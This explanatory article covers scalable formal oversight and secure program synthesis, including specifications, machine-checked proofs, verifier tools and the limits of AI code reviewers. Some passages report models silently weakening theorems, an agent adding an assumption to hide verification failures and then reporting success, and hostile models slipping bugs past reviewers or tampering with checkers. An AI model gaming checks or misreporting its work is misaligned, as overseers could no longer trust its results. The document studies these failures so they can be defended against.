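# Scalable Formal Oversight and Secure Program Synthesis

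## What are scalable formal oversight and secure program synthesis?

AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. Scalable formal oversight (SFO) is a research programme in AI safety that addresses this problem with mechanical checking. People state in a formal language what an AI system's work must or must not do, and an ordinary program with no AI in it accepts or rejects the work against that statement. The most developed part of SFO is secure program synthesis (SPS), in which people ask an AI system for a program, a precise statement of what would make that program secure, and a proof that the program meets the statement. The names are recent, but the techniques go back to mathematical logic and to decades of slow, expensive work on proving software correct by hand.

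In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it enters a product. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares software firms before and after they adopted coding agents, tools that carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the paper's November 2026 revision, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After adoption, lines of code rose by 44% and proposed changes by 35.7%, but finished tasks rose by only 13.7%, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. Much of the extra code waited for review, and the time between an engineer's submission and a reviewer's approval grew by 56.1%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even steeper drop-off from code changes to releases among more than 100,000 developers on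 the code-hosting site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools together raised saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the Harvard data, Woodruff notes, and firms moved labour from writing code to reading it, so the data do not show that review has collapsed. But 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a firm cannot easily hire more of those people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This does not show that the tools are useless, because the teams with the worst backlogs may well be the first to adopt them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the AI reviewer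 that OpenAI runs on all its internal code changes, Trębacz gives the target for any remedy, which is that people's ability to verify code must grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

### Scalable formal oversight

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions of the older phrase "scalable oversight." Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited human supervision when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Neither definition specifies a method or mentions logic or proof. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

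"Formal" refers to the use of formal languages, which have exact rules of grammar and meaning, so a machine can check whether a text obeys them. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, Max von Hippel (2026) credits the term "scalable formal oversight" (SFO) to Mike Dodds, of the software assurance company Galois, and Evan Miyazono, who founded the non-profit Atlas Computing. The same words appeared a little earlier, in a different order, in the title of Miyazono's recorded talk *Formal Scalable Oversight @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2024*. Another of his talks, *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, builds on guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 framework in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that a machine can verify.

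Von Hippel, a computer scientist who co-founded the start-up Benchify, wrote the first full statement of the agenda in early 2026. He uses "scalable formal oversight" (SFO) for any scheme that relies on formality "to put AI in a box", and acknowledges that many people had hinted at the idea before it had a name. In all of these schemes, the supervisor does not need to know how the model works or what its goals are, because the check applies to the model's output or to the action it tries to take.

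### Secure program synthesis and its notation

In March 2026 von Hippel, Simon Henniger, Quinn Dougherty and Miyazono defined secure program synthesis as a triple task: produce a program S, a specification φ that spells out which behaviour counts as secure for that program, and a proof P that the program meets the specification. They compress this into one line:

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

S is the program, and φ (phi) is the specification, a formula that is true of some programs and false of others. The double turnstile ⊨ means "satisfies", so S ⊨ φ is the claim that φ holds however S runs. This claim can be true without anyone knowing it. The single turnstile ⊢ means "proves", and P is the proof, a finite text in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The whole line means "P proves that S satisfies φ". This is shorthand, since logic textbooks normally put assumptions, rather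 than a proof, to the left of ⊢. The notation separates a fact about a program (the part in brackets) from the evidence for that fact, which a machine can check line by line.

The word "secure" adds no mathematical condition to the definition. For a web shop, φ might require that no text typed into a form can run as a database command, and for a digital currency, that nobody can spend the same coin twice. No formula captures security in general, because what counts as a breach depends on what the program's users want from it. The four authors go further and regard the usual distinction between "secure" and "correct" as meaningless. They argue that attackers build their attacks out of small unintended behaviours that look harmless one at a time, so a secure program has to be a correct one. They also warn that nobody can write φ completely independently of S, since φ describes the observable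 behaviour of that particular program. This is why they treat the three outputs as a single task.

SPS is a subset of SFO because it always checks an AI system's output mechanically against a formal statement, which is all that SFO requires. Von Hippel's open letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes SPS as one SFO technique and the runtime monitor as another. A runtime monitor is software that watches an AI agent while it works and enforces an access policy on each action. For example, the policy might let an agent read a customer database but forbid it to send the contents elsewhere. The monitor applies a formal rule to the agent's actions, but the agent doesn't have to write a program or prove anything.

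### The largest number in a list

A function that returns the largest number in a list is small enough to show all three parts. Call the list L and the result m. A specification usually has a precondition, which says what the caller must supply, and a postcondition, which says what must be true when the code finishes. Here they are:

- Precondition: L contains at least one number.
- Postcondition: m ∈ L, and for every x ∈ L, x ≤ m.

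The symbol ∈ means "is in", so the result has to occur in the list, and no element of the list may exceed it. Without the membership condition, a program could return a number bigger than anything in the list, and without the upper bound it could return any element. Together the conditions allow only one answer. If m and n both met the postcondition, then m ≤ n (because m is in the list and n is an upper bound) and n ≤ m by the same reasoning, so m = n. The specification leaves open how the program should find that answer.

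A short implementation in the language Python goes through the list once and remembers the best candidate so far:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = next(iter(numbers))
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The second line takes the first number as the initial candidate. A programmer or a model could easily write `best = 0` there instead. The faulty version gives the right answer on every list that contains a positive number, such as 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, so a busy reviewer might well pass it. But on the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

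Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, would soon produce an all-negative list. Rarer faults are harder to find. A list of ten 64-bit integers can take 2⁶⁴⁰ values, more than 10¹⁹², and testing might never find a fault that occurs on only one of them. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, an account of a career in both fields, Donaldson (2026) recalls Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none.

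A proof covers all the lists at once. The proof for this function uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. The invariant here is that `best` occurs in the list and is at least as large as every number examined so far. It holds at the start because `best` is the first number and the loop has examined nothing. Suppose it holds before some pass, and the next number is x. If x is greater than `best`, the code replaces `best` with x, which is in the list and larger than every number examined before it. If x is not greater, `best` stays the same and is still at least as large as every number examined, including x. Either way, the invariant still holds after the pass. The list is finite, so the loop ends after examining every number, at which point the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

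With `best = 0`, the argument fails at its first step because 0 doesn't occur in every list. This failure identifies the faulty line even if nobody has thought of negative numbers. In the notation above, S is the six lines of Python, φ is the pair of conditions, and P is the argument in the previous paragraph once it is written in a form that a machine can check.

### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

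Two families of tools check such arguments, and they divide the labour differently.

With an automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, the engineer writes the code and annotates it with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool turns the annotated code into logical formulas. For the list function, one formula would be roughly "if `best` is at least as large as everything so far, and x is greater than `best`, then x is at least as large as everything so far". The tool passes each formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make the formula false. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formula holds. The engineer never sees the steps of the proof. Donaldson calls this style "auto-active" and warns that solvers fall back on heuristics for harder formulas, so even renaming a variable can break a proof that previously worked. Amazon Web Services,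 a heavy user of Dafny, has reported production code that stopped verifying after small edits elsewhere.

With a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user states the theorem and supplies the argument by choosing the induction, splitting the cases and citing the lemmas. The kernel, a small core program, then accepts or rejects the result. The argument can be as intricate as the problem needs, which matters for software whose correctness depends on deep reasoning, but somebody has to find it and spell it out. The difference between proof assistants and automated verifiers is one of degree, since proof assistants automate some steps and users of automated verifiers often write lemmas by hand.

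Both kinds of tool verify that the code meets the specification, but neither performs validation, which means checking that the specification is the right one. Suppose the list holds temperatures from a factory's sensors, and a broken sensor reports 9,999 degrees. The verified function returns 9,999, as φ requires, but the operator wanted the hottest real temperature. A reader's comment under von Hippel's post, with which von Hippel agreed, describes formalization as splitting one hard question in two. A machine can check whether the work follows from the specification, but no check within the formal system can settle whether the specification accurately describes the world.

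### Where the idea comes from

People have wanted to derive programs from statements of what they should do for about as long as programming languages have existed. The logician Alonzo Church posed this as a mathematical problem in 1957, in a talk at a Cornell University summer institute that Friedman (1963) reviewed under its title, *Application of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (Rabinovich and Fattal, 2024) gives the modern statement. A formula φ(I, O) relates an endless stream of inputs I to an endless stream of outputs O, and the question is whether there is an operator F such that φ(I, F(I)) holds for every I. For a lift, I would be the button presses, O the movements of the cabin, and φ might require that every call eventually brings the lift to that floor. A solution has to decide whether any controller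 could meet this requirement whatever the passengers do, and ideally build one.

In 1969, Büchi and Landweber found a procedure for specifications in a particular logic and controllers with a fixed, finite memory. This solved the problem in principle for that class, but in practice synthesis took too much computation. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), a thesis that develops synthesis methods for a richer logic, cites a result by Pnueli and Rosner for linear temporal logic. This is a popular notation for saying what must happen always or eventually. Synthesis from such specifications is complete for doubly exponential time, so in the worst case the work grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification, and adding one symbol can square the running time.

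Researchers who wanted usable tools therefore focused on one kind of programming task at a time. They described the candidate programs as a mathematical space and searched it with solvers. Von Hippel and his co-authors think this work rarely produced anything of practical use, with exceptions in chip design and in the Excel feature that fills in a column automatically.

In a separate tradition, people wrote the program themselves and proved it correct afterwards. Two famous examples are seL4 and CompCert. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C, and Donaldson puts its main proofs at about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or nineteen lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert, a compiler for C, has 42,000 lines of Coq. About 6,000 of these are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages involved, and the other 32,000 prove that the compiled program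 does what the source program specifies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of another verified compiler, puts the labour at roughly 20 person-years for the verification of seL4, or about 435 lines of kernel code per person-year, and 3 person-years for CompCert.

After finishing the original proofs, the seL4 team added one new mechanism to the kernel, and updating the proofs took about another person-year. The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this problem in a 1979 critique, which Donaldson quotes. They argued that real programs keep changing, and that there is no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. For nearly half a century, this was a strong argument against formally verifying software outside a few critical systems.

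### What language models changed

Proofs and loop invariants are hard for people to write but easy for a machine to check. Donaldson thinks this makes writing them an unusually good task for large language models. A model can keep proposing candidates even when some are wrong, because a kernel checks them and rejects the bad ones. A hallucinated step wastes time, but it won't be accepted as long as the checker works correctly. He says models' ability improved sharply with the frontier models of late 2025.

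The essay on machine-checked proofs describes an example from early 2026. Its author had attempted, and given up on, a correctness proof for one stage of the CertiRocq compiler. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, produced the proof in about 96 hours, writing 7,800 lines of Rocq. The author typed none of it, but pointed the agent at the next task and explained the reasoning in plain English when it got stuck. A comparable proof had earlier taken the author several months. The result is hard to dismiss as a sign that proofs were becoming less work to produce. But it is one expert's report on one proof, and the agent had a published proof of a related stage to imitate, so it is a poor guide to how a model would do on software that nobody had thought about formally.

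When proofs take less work to produce, more properties also become worth proving. The Rust compiler guarantees some kinds of safety for every program it accepts, but it does not guarantee, for example, that a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide this for all programs. There may still be a proof for a particular program, but someone or something has to find it. Classical tools mostly kept to questions that an algorithm could always decide. Tools built on language models can attempt the others case by case, using a proof checker to check each attempt.

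Techniques that automatically explore all the states of a system still face an exponential number of them, and Donaldson doubts that a clever model fundamentally changes that. His hunch is that models are good at writing proofs because it is more like programming than like solving a worst-case search problem.

SPS also changes where the specification comes from. Church took φ as given, and the people who verified seL4 and CompCert wrote it themselves and knew what they meant by it. SPS has to produce φ along with the program and the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that current models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. In the list example, a model that couldn't prove the membership condition could delete it, and the kernel would accept a proof of what was left.

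## Why might proofs help people supervise AI systems they do not trust?

The argument for supervising AI systems with proofs predates those systems. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagined receiving computer files that supposedly proved Fermat's Last Theorem but were far too long to read. He separated the formal question "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from the informal question "What theorem is it?", which requires a person to read the statement and decide whether it means what the sender claims. In the same year, George Necula published a similar idea for software, called proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted producer supplies code along with a proof that it meets the user's safety policy (described briefly in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, 2026).

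With an AI system as the sender, the argument has four premises:

1. A proof may be hard to find, but a machine can check a finished proof by applying fixed rules.
2. The check gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.
3. Once the proof passes, a person who wants to know what it establishes needs to read only the specification, the definitions behind it and the assumptions.
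4. Reading those takes much less effort than reading the code and the proof.

If all four hold, people can supervise work that they could not have produced and have no time to read.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A small logic puzzle shows why checking can be easier than finding. Let x and y each be true or false, and try to satisfy four conditions at once:

- (1) x or y
- (2) x or not y
- (3) not x or y
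- (4) not x or not y

Trying all four combinations shows that this is impossible. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a solver may have to search for a long time. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses this puzzle to explain a proof format in which each step cites the conditions and earlier steps it depends on. Step 5 cites conditions 1 and 2 to conclude that x is true, because if x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 cites step 5 and conditions 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. The checker follows the citations, so it never has to search.

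Real proofs of this kind can be enormous. Some ran to 4.6 gigabytes in tests by Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet. Checking a proof can also take nearly as long as finding it. Philipp had AI agents build checkers for the 3,726 logical queries that the verifier Verus generated from 20 packages of code. Rechecking the answers took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, while the original verification with Verus took 1,405 seconds. But the argument only requires that checking take little human attention, and running a laptop for 22 minutes takes almost none.

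A bigger problem is that many verification tools don't check a proof at all. Verus relies on a solver called z3, so users have to trust a large search program in which dozens of bugs have produced wrong answers. To fix this, Philipp modified z3 to write out its reasoning, which small verified checkers can then examine.

Pollack had seen the same difficulty in an older prover, NQTHM. One of its creators, J Moore, remarked that anyone who wanted to believe its results would do better to read all the proofs than the prover's code, because the code was longer. Pollack's solution was to recheck finished proofs with a separate program simple enough for a person to understand. Lean now supports this kind of rechecking. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says users can export their proofs and run them through several checkers, two of which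 are themselves verified.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

The second premise holds up well if an AI system only makes mistakes, since the checker rejects hallucinated steps. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. A model that games its task is harder to deal with. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that couldn't prove some of what the verifier required. The agent added an assumption that made the failures disappear, then reported success.

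The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of Lean's official manual, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and compares the proved theorem with the trusted file. So people can do without trust in the author only if the author has no control over the statement, the permitted assumptions or the machine that runs the check. (Even then, a fault in the checker could let a false proof through.)

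Checkers also reject some good work. A program can be safe even though nobody has found a proof that it is, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. For supervision, rejecting good work is a better error than accepting bad work. Philipp notes that wrongly rejecting a proof reduces coverage but never soundness. Still, a supervisor who accepts only proved work gets little use from a model that can rarely prove anything.

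### What is left for people to read

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument. Brando Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote it after a colleague worried that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim, trust and move on. Miranda replies that checking in mathematics has two parts, which this worry treats as one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The verifier can check the long proof (the answer), while a person checks whether the Lean statement expresses the one-line theorem (the question).

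Miranda accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that proofs wouldn't help if people read the statements carelessly. After an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, he added that he didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He thinks this makes the division of labour more urgent. He also suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. He gives no example of how, but supervising code doesn't depend on that claim.

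Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable example because its statement is short and uses only familiar ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, but in software they can still be long. In CompCert, someone who reads only the 4,000 lines of language definitions can skip nine-tenths of the text. Compared with an ordinary review of the 6,000-line compiler, though, this saves only a third of the reading, and perhaps no time at all if formal definitions take longer to read than code. The reader still gains stronger assurance, because nobody can establish that a compiler is correct just by reading it.

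In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) tested the division of labour on a whole computer system. Over five weeks, he directed a small group of AI agents that produced a verified compiler, other software and a small processor design, which was sent for manufacture. He read none of the proofs. He found that formal statements are also hard to read, so for each one the agents wrote a simplified restatement and proved that the original implies it. The restatement may therefore leave out part of what the agents proved, but it can't overstate it. The trial doesn't show that an ordinary engineer could do this, because Hickey is a specialist in formal methods. The proofs also didn't cover the entire chip. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 memory elements came from machine-checked sources.

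Philipp's project gives a better idea of how hard it is to get specifications right. One specification, a formal account of a language that Verus uses internally, failed four of six independent reviews, even though the project's automated validator had reported full success every time. In one round, a reviewer constructed a false query that the system marked as both validated and certified.

The conclusion therefore follows only if people can state the requirement formally, and can read the statement and its definitions well enough to notice mistakes in them. The checker must be sound, and the AI system must be unable to tamper with it. The system must also find proofs for enough useful work to be worth running. The argument is attractive mainly because none of these conditions requires the system to have good intentions.

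### The comparison with AI reviewers

In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, von Hippel claims that formal oversight has two advantages over other approaches to AI safety. The first is that it does not depend on the model, so a new model requires no new theory of how it thinks. But von Hippel acknowledges that a more capable model would also be better at finding faults in the verifier. The second is that once people have expressed the safety criteria formally, reliability depends on the formal tool instead of on "some messy statistical problem". This is true of the proof check, but the person reading the specification will still sometimes make mistakes.

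The usual alternative is to have a second AI system review the first one's code. Trębacz reports results from late 2025 for OpenAI's AI reviewer, which commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Those comments led authors to change their code 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. The reviewer caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms once it could see the whole codebase and run the code. According to Trębacz, it has found problems serious enough to block a launch.

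OpenAI deliberately lets some bugs through in order to avoid burying engineers in false alarms. The reviewer should comment only when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bug would take up ten hours, checking a comment takes one hour and a false alarm wastes one more. The reviewer should then not report any suspicion that is less than about 18% likely to be right. In her talk on the system, Trębacz recalls thinking that some comments on her code were wrong, and realising only after an hour of digging that they were right. When the reviewer makes no comment, it has only found nothing it rates as worth an engineer's time, and Trębacz warns that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. A proof that the code meets its specification, by contrast, covers every input.

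Newer AI reviewers can miss very few errors on some tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, though they wrongly rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports much worse results on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, although the gain may reflect the second model's ability more than its independence. These figures are hard to apply to new code, because a miss rate depends heavily on which errors the testers chose.

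Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different bugs. If two reviewers each miss 3.5% of bugs independently, both will miss about 0.12%, or one bug in 800. If they have the same blind spots, both will miss 3.5%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a generator and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case, because they share training data and architecture. At OpenAI, the generator and reviewer are the same underlying model. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, concedes that blind spots may be correlated and recommends requiring agreement among several different models.

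This matters most when the author may be hostile. A model that wants to get a bug past review can pick one that reviewers tend to miss, so a reviewer's average performance on planted bugs is weak evidence about that case. Trębacz reports no sign so far that OpenAI's reviewer has become less effective on Codex's code, although with less time to think, its performance fell faster on that code than on human-written code. AI review does have the large advantage of working without a specification. It can point out a confusing design or a misunderstood request, which a proof would reveal only if someone had thought to specify it.

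### One specification generator for many tasks

Even if every specification is short, people still have to read one for each task. For Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, people instead wrote and reviewed a task-level specification generator, a program that produces the specification for any task of a certain kind. This reduces human oversight from O(n), proportional to the number of tasks n, to O(1), a constant amount.

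This works when the task itself determines what a correct result is. In translation from one programming language to another, the new program must be equivalent to the old one, but this means a faithful translation of an insecure program is just as insecure. Theorem also lists optimization and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behaviour) as tasks of this kind. It argues that many new features can also count as transformations of existing ones, but its trial tested only translation.

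In the trial, AI agents were asked to translate 1,276 statements into Lean from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in the proof assistant Rocq. Theorem's generator, rocq-dove, read each Rocq statement and produced a theorem that any valid translation had to satisfy. An agent wrote the Lean version, and a separate tool converted it back into Rocq so that both versions were in the same language. The agent then had to prove them equivalent. A grader confirmed that the proof was valid, that it proved the required theorem and that it used no unsupported assumptions.

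The standard definition of "equivalent" for data types is isomorphism, which means that there are functions in both directions that undo each other. But under this definition all true propositions are equivalent in Lean, so the trivial proposition "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore required the parts to correspond as well. A translation of F(A, B) must have the form F′(A′, B′), where A′ matches A, B′ matches B, and F′ matches F on every pair of matching inputs. With isomorphism alone, the generator would have accepted worthless translations throughout the book. People need to review a generator only once, but any mistake they miss affects every task.

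The agents translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard, and the other 33 depended on them. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Over 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, so the agents could rely on translations that had already been verified. A model never succeeded when it tried to handle more than nine of these dependencies at once.

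Theorem calculated its claimed 350-fold speed-up by comparing those 15 hours with an estimate of how long people would have taken. It surveyed earlier verification projects and found a median of 2,558 lines of program verified per person-year. At that rate, the textbook's statements, which come to about 6,000 lines, would take roughly 2.3 person-years, close to Theorem's figure of 2.5. At 2,080 working hours a year, 2.5 person-years is 5,200 hours, or about 347 times 15. Theorem's appendix instead applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of finished proof, which would give 84 years, but the rate is for lines of program.

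The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the time spent building the generator, the grader and the software that ran the agents, which Theorem doesn't report. If building them had taken a hypothetical 1,000 hours, the speed-up on this first book would have been about five-fold. The speed-up would rise as people reused the generator on other books. A textbook is also easier material than most software, and the models had probably seen this one in training. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a later collaboration with Theorem on 123 open-source libraries.

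### How reading time grows

The table below compares the human hours needed under three arrangements, using only illustrative numbers. Each task produces 500 lines of code, and a reviewer reads 250 lines an hour, so reading all the code takes two hours per task. A specification has 25 lines, which take half an hour because formal text is slower to read. A generator takes a one-time 200 hours to write and review.

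| Tasks | Read every line | Read one specification per task | Write and review one generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 hours | 5 hours | 200 hours |
| 100 | 200 hours | 50 hours | 200 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 500 hours | 200 hours |
| 10,000 | 20,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 200 hours |

Reading specifications takes a quarter of the work of line-by-line review, but that work still grows tenfold if AI output does. The generator isn't worth the effort for ten tasks. It becomes less work than line-by-line review at 100 tasks, and less work than reading individual specifications at 400.

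In practice, the figures in the last column would rise somewhat with the number of tasks. The 15 hours of manual work in Theorem's trial averaged 42 seconds per statement, and the same rate would add about 118 hours over 10,000 tasks. Tasks that don't fit the generator would add far more. If a quarter of the 10,000 needed their own specifications, people would spend 1,250 hours reading them, over six times as long as they spent on the generator.

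## How does an AI system produce code with a proof?

A short specification saves people time only if a model can produce code and a proof that the checker accepts. Models often fail on the first attempt, so most systems run a loop in which the model writes a candidate, a verifier or proof assistant checks it, and the model uses the error messages to revise it. Researchers call it vericoding when a language model writes verified code from a formal specification that people supply.

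### The generate, check and repair loop

One trip through the loop has up to six steps:

1. The model plans which functions and data types the program needs.
2. A person or the model states the specification in a formal language.
3. The model writes the implementation.
4. The model adds annotations for an automated verifier, or writes a proof for a proof assistant.
5. The tool accepts the result or returns error messages.
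6. The model decides whether the fault lies in the proof, the code or the plan, revises that part and runs the check again.

The last step can be hard because an error message shows where a proof failed, but the cause may be a much earlier decision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) gives an example from using the coding agent Claude Code to formalize in Lean a 2009 paper on concurrent programs. The agent first wrote a plan. It then stated each theorem with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and later worked on the proof by running the build, reading the errors and editing. One theorem turned out to be false because of a data type chosen earlier, so the agent had to replace the type and rework the definitions and proofs that used it.

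The agent produced 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway through the plan, but the author thinks that doing it by hand would have been faster. Sometimes the agent tried the same fix over and over. Conceptual mistakes that caused no build error did the most damage, because the agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments and later relied on them. Models have improved a lot since then, but error messages still help only with mistakes that the checker can detect.

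### Linear search, from rejection to proof

Linear search checks a list from left to right and returns the position of the first element that equals a target. If the target is absent, the version below returns the length of the list. It adapts an example by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. The three lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification, and `==>` means "implies".

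```
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != target
{
  n := 0;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length
  {
    if a[n] == target { return; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The first postcondition requires the answer n to be between 0 and the length of the array. The second requires the target to be at position n, unless n is the length. The third requires that the target not occur before position n. When n is the length, the third postcondition covers the whole array, so the target is absent.

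This code is correct, but Dafny rejects it. For this kind of failure, Dafny reports "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path", with a line number. The Viper Project's *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for a verifier of Go programs, omits the same fact from a linear search and gets a similar message, "Postcondition might not hold."

Dafny rejects the method because it checks the loop without running it. It considers a single pass that starts from any state the invariants allow, which covers every possible pass at once. Here the only invariant gives the range of n. For the array 7, 3, 7 with target 7, the invariant allows n = 2, and from that state the method returns 2, although the target also occurs at position 0. A real run would return 0 immediately and never reach n = 2, but the annotations don't rule that state out.

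The repair is one more invariant:

```
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != target
```

The new invariant holds at the start because no positions come before n. In each pass, the method either finds the target and returns, or finds a different element and moves on, so the invariant still holds for the next n. The third postcondition is the same statement as the invariant, so both ways of leaving the method now satisfy it. The model added the invariant without changing any code that the computer will execute.

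In other cases the model writes an invariant that is false. Ma and colleagues print the log of a model verifying a method that checks whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The model's first invariant said that a running counter never exceeds one, which is false if the key appears twice. Dafny reported that the loop might not maintain this invariant. On its second attempt, the model replaced it with one linking the counter to the method's yes-or-no answer. It needed two more attempts to establish that the loop had covered the whole array.

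### The same task in Verus and Lean

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching specifications of 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. One of the algorithms, closely related to the search above, takes a sorted list and returns the first position whose element is at least as large as the target.

In Dafny, the proof again consists mainly of loop invariants. Verus works on Rust code. Rust is a language for systems software, where a position in a list is a machine integer with a limited range. Logical statements use mathematical integers, so the proof has to convert between the two. If the list is sorted and one element is at least as large as the target, so are all the later ones. This step takes a single assertion in Dafny, but the Verus proof spells it out.

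The Lean version replaces the loop with a function that examines position i and, if necessary, calls itself on position i + 1. One of its inputs is a proof that every element before i is smaller than the target, which is the loop invariant in another form. To call itself on i + 1, the function has to build the corresponding proof for i + 1, which it does by combining the proof it received with the comparison it just made at position i. Lean can fill in small steps of integer arithmetic automatically, but the model still has to find this argument and write it out.

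These differences affect how well repair works. Zhao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) over 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny, it fixed most syntax and type errors early and then worked on the logic, and its pass rate nearly tripled. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through the last round. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist or failed to apply real ones. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds in all three languages. Given the same total number of attempts, it did about as well starting over each time as repairing earlier work.

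### Extracting ordinary code from a proof assistant

Proof assistants such as Rocq are also programming languages, so a model can write a program in Rocq, prove it correct there and then convert it into ordinary code. This conversion, called extraction, discards the proofs and translates the functions. The main restriction is that Rocq's functions are pure, meaning they only compute a result from their inputs, so reading a file or printing to a screen has to happen in separate code.

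Fang and Xiong (2026) used this design in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* to build a RISC-V interpreter, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions that a processor can execute. Claude Opus 4.7 served as three agents. The planning agent turned the RISC-V manual's description of each instruction into a list of data types, functions and properties to prove. The coding agent wrote the functions in Rocq, and the proving agent stated the properties formally and proved them. If several repairs of a proof failed, the proving agent stopped patching it and compared the theorem and the code with the original requirement.

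For an instruction called JALR, which jumps to a new address and stores the address to return to, the plan listed these properties:

- The chosen register receives the return address.
- The processor continues at the correct new address, with its last bit set to zero.
- That last bit is always zero.
- Memory, all other registers and the rest of the processor's state stay the same.

The last property is easy to forget. Without it, a function could jump to the right place, store the right return address and also overwrite an unrelated register.

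The system covered all 47 instructions within 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It produced 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, of which 922 were properties and proofs. Extraction turned the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input, output and integration. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging.

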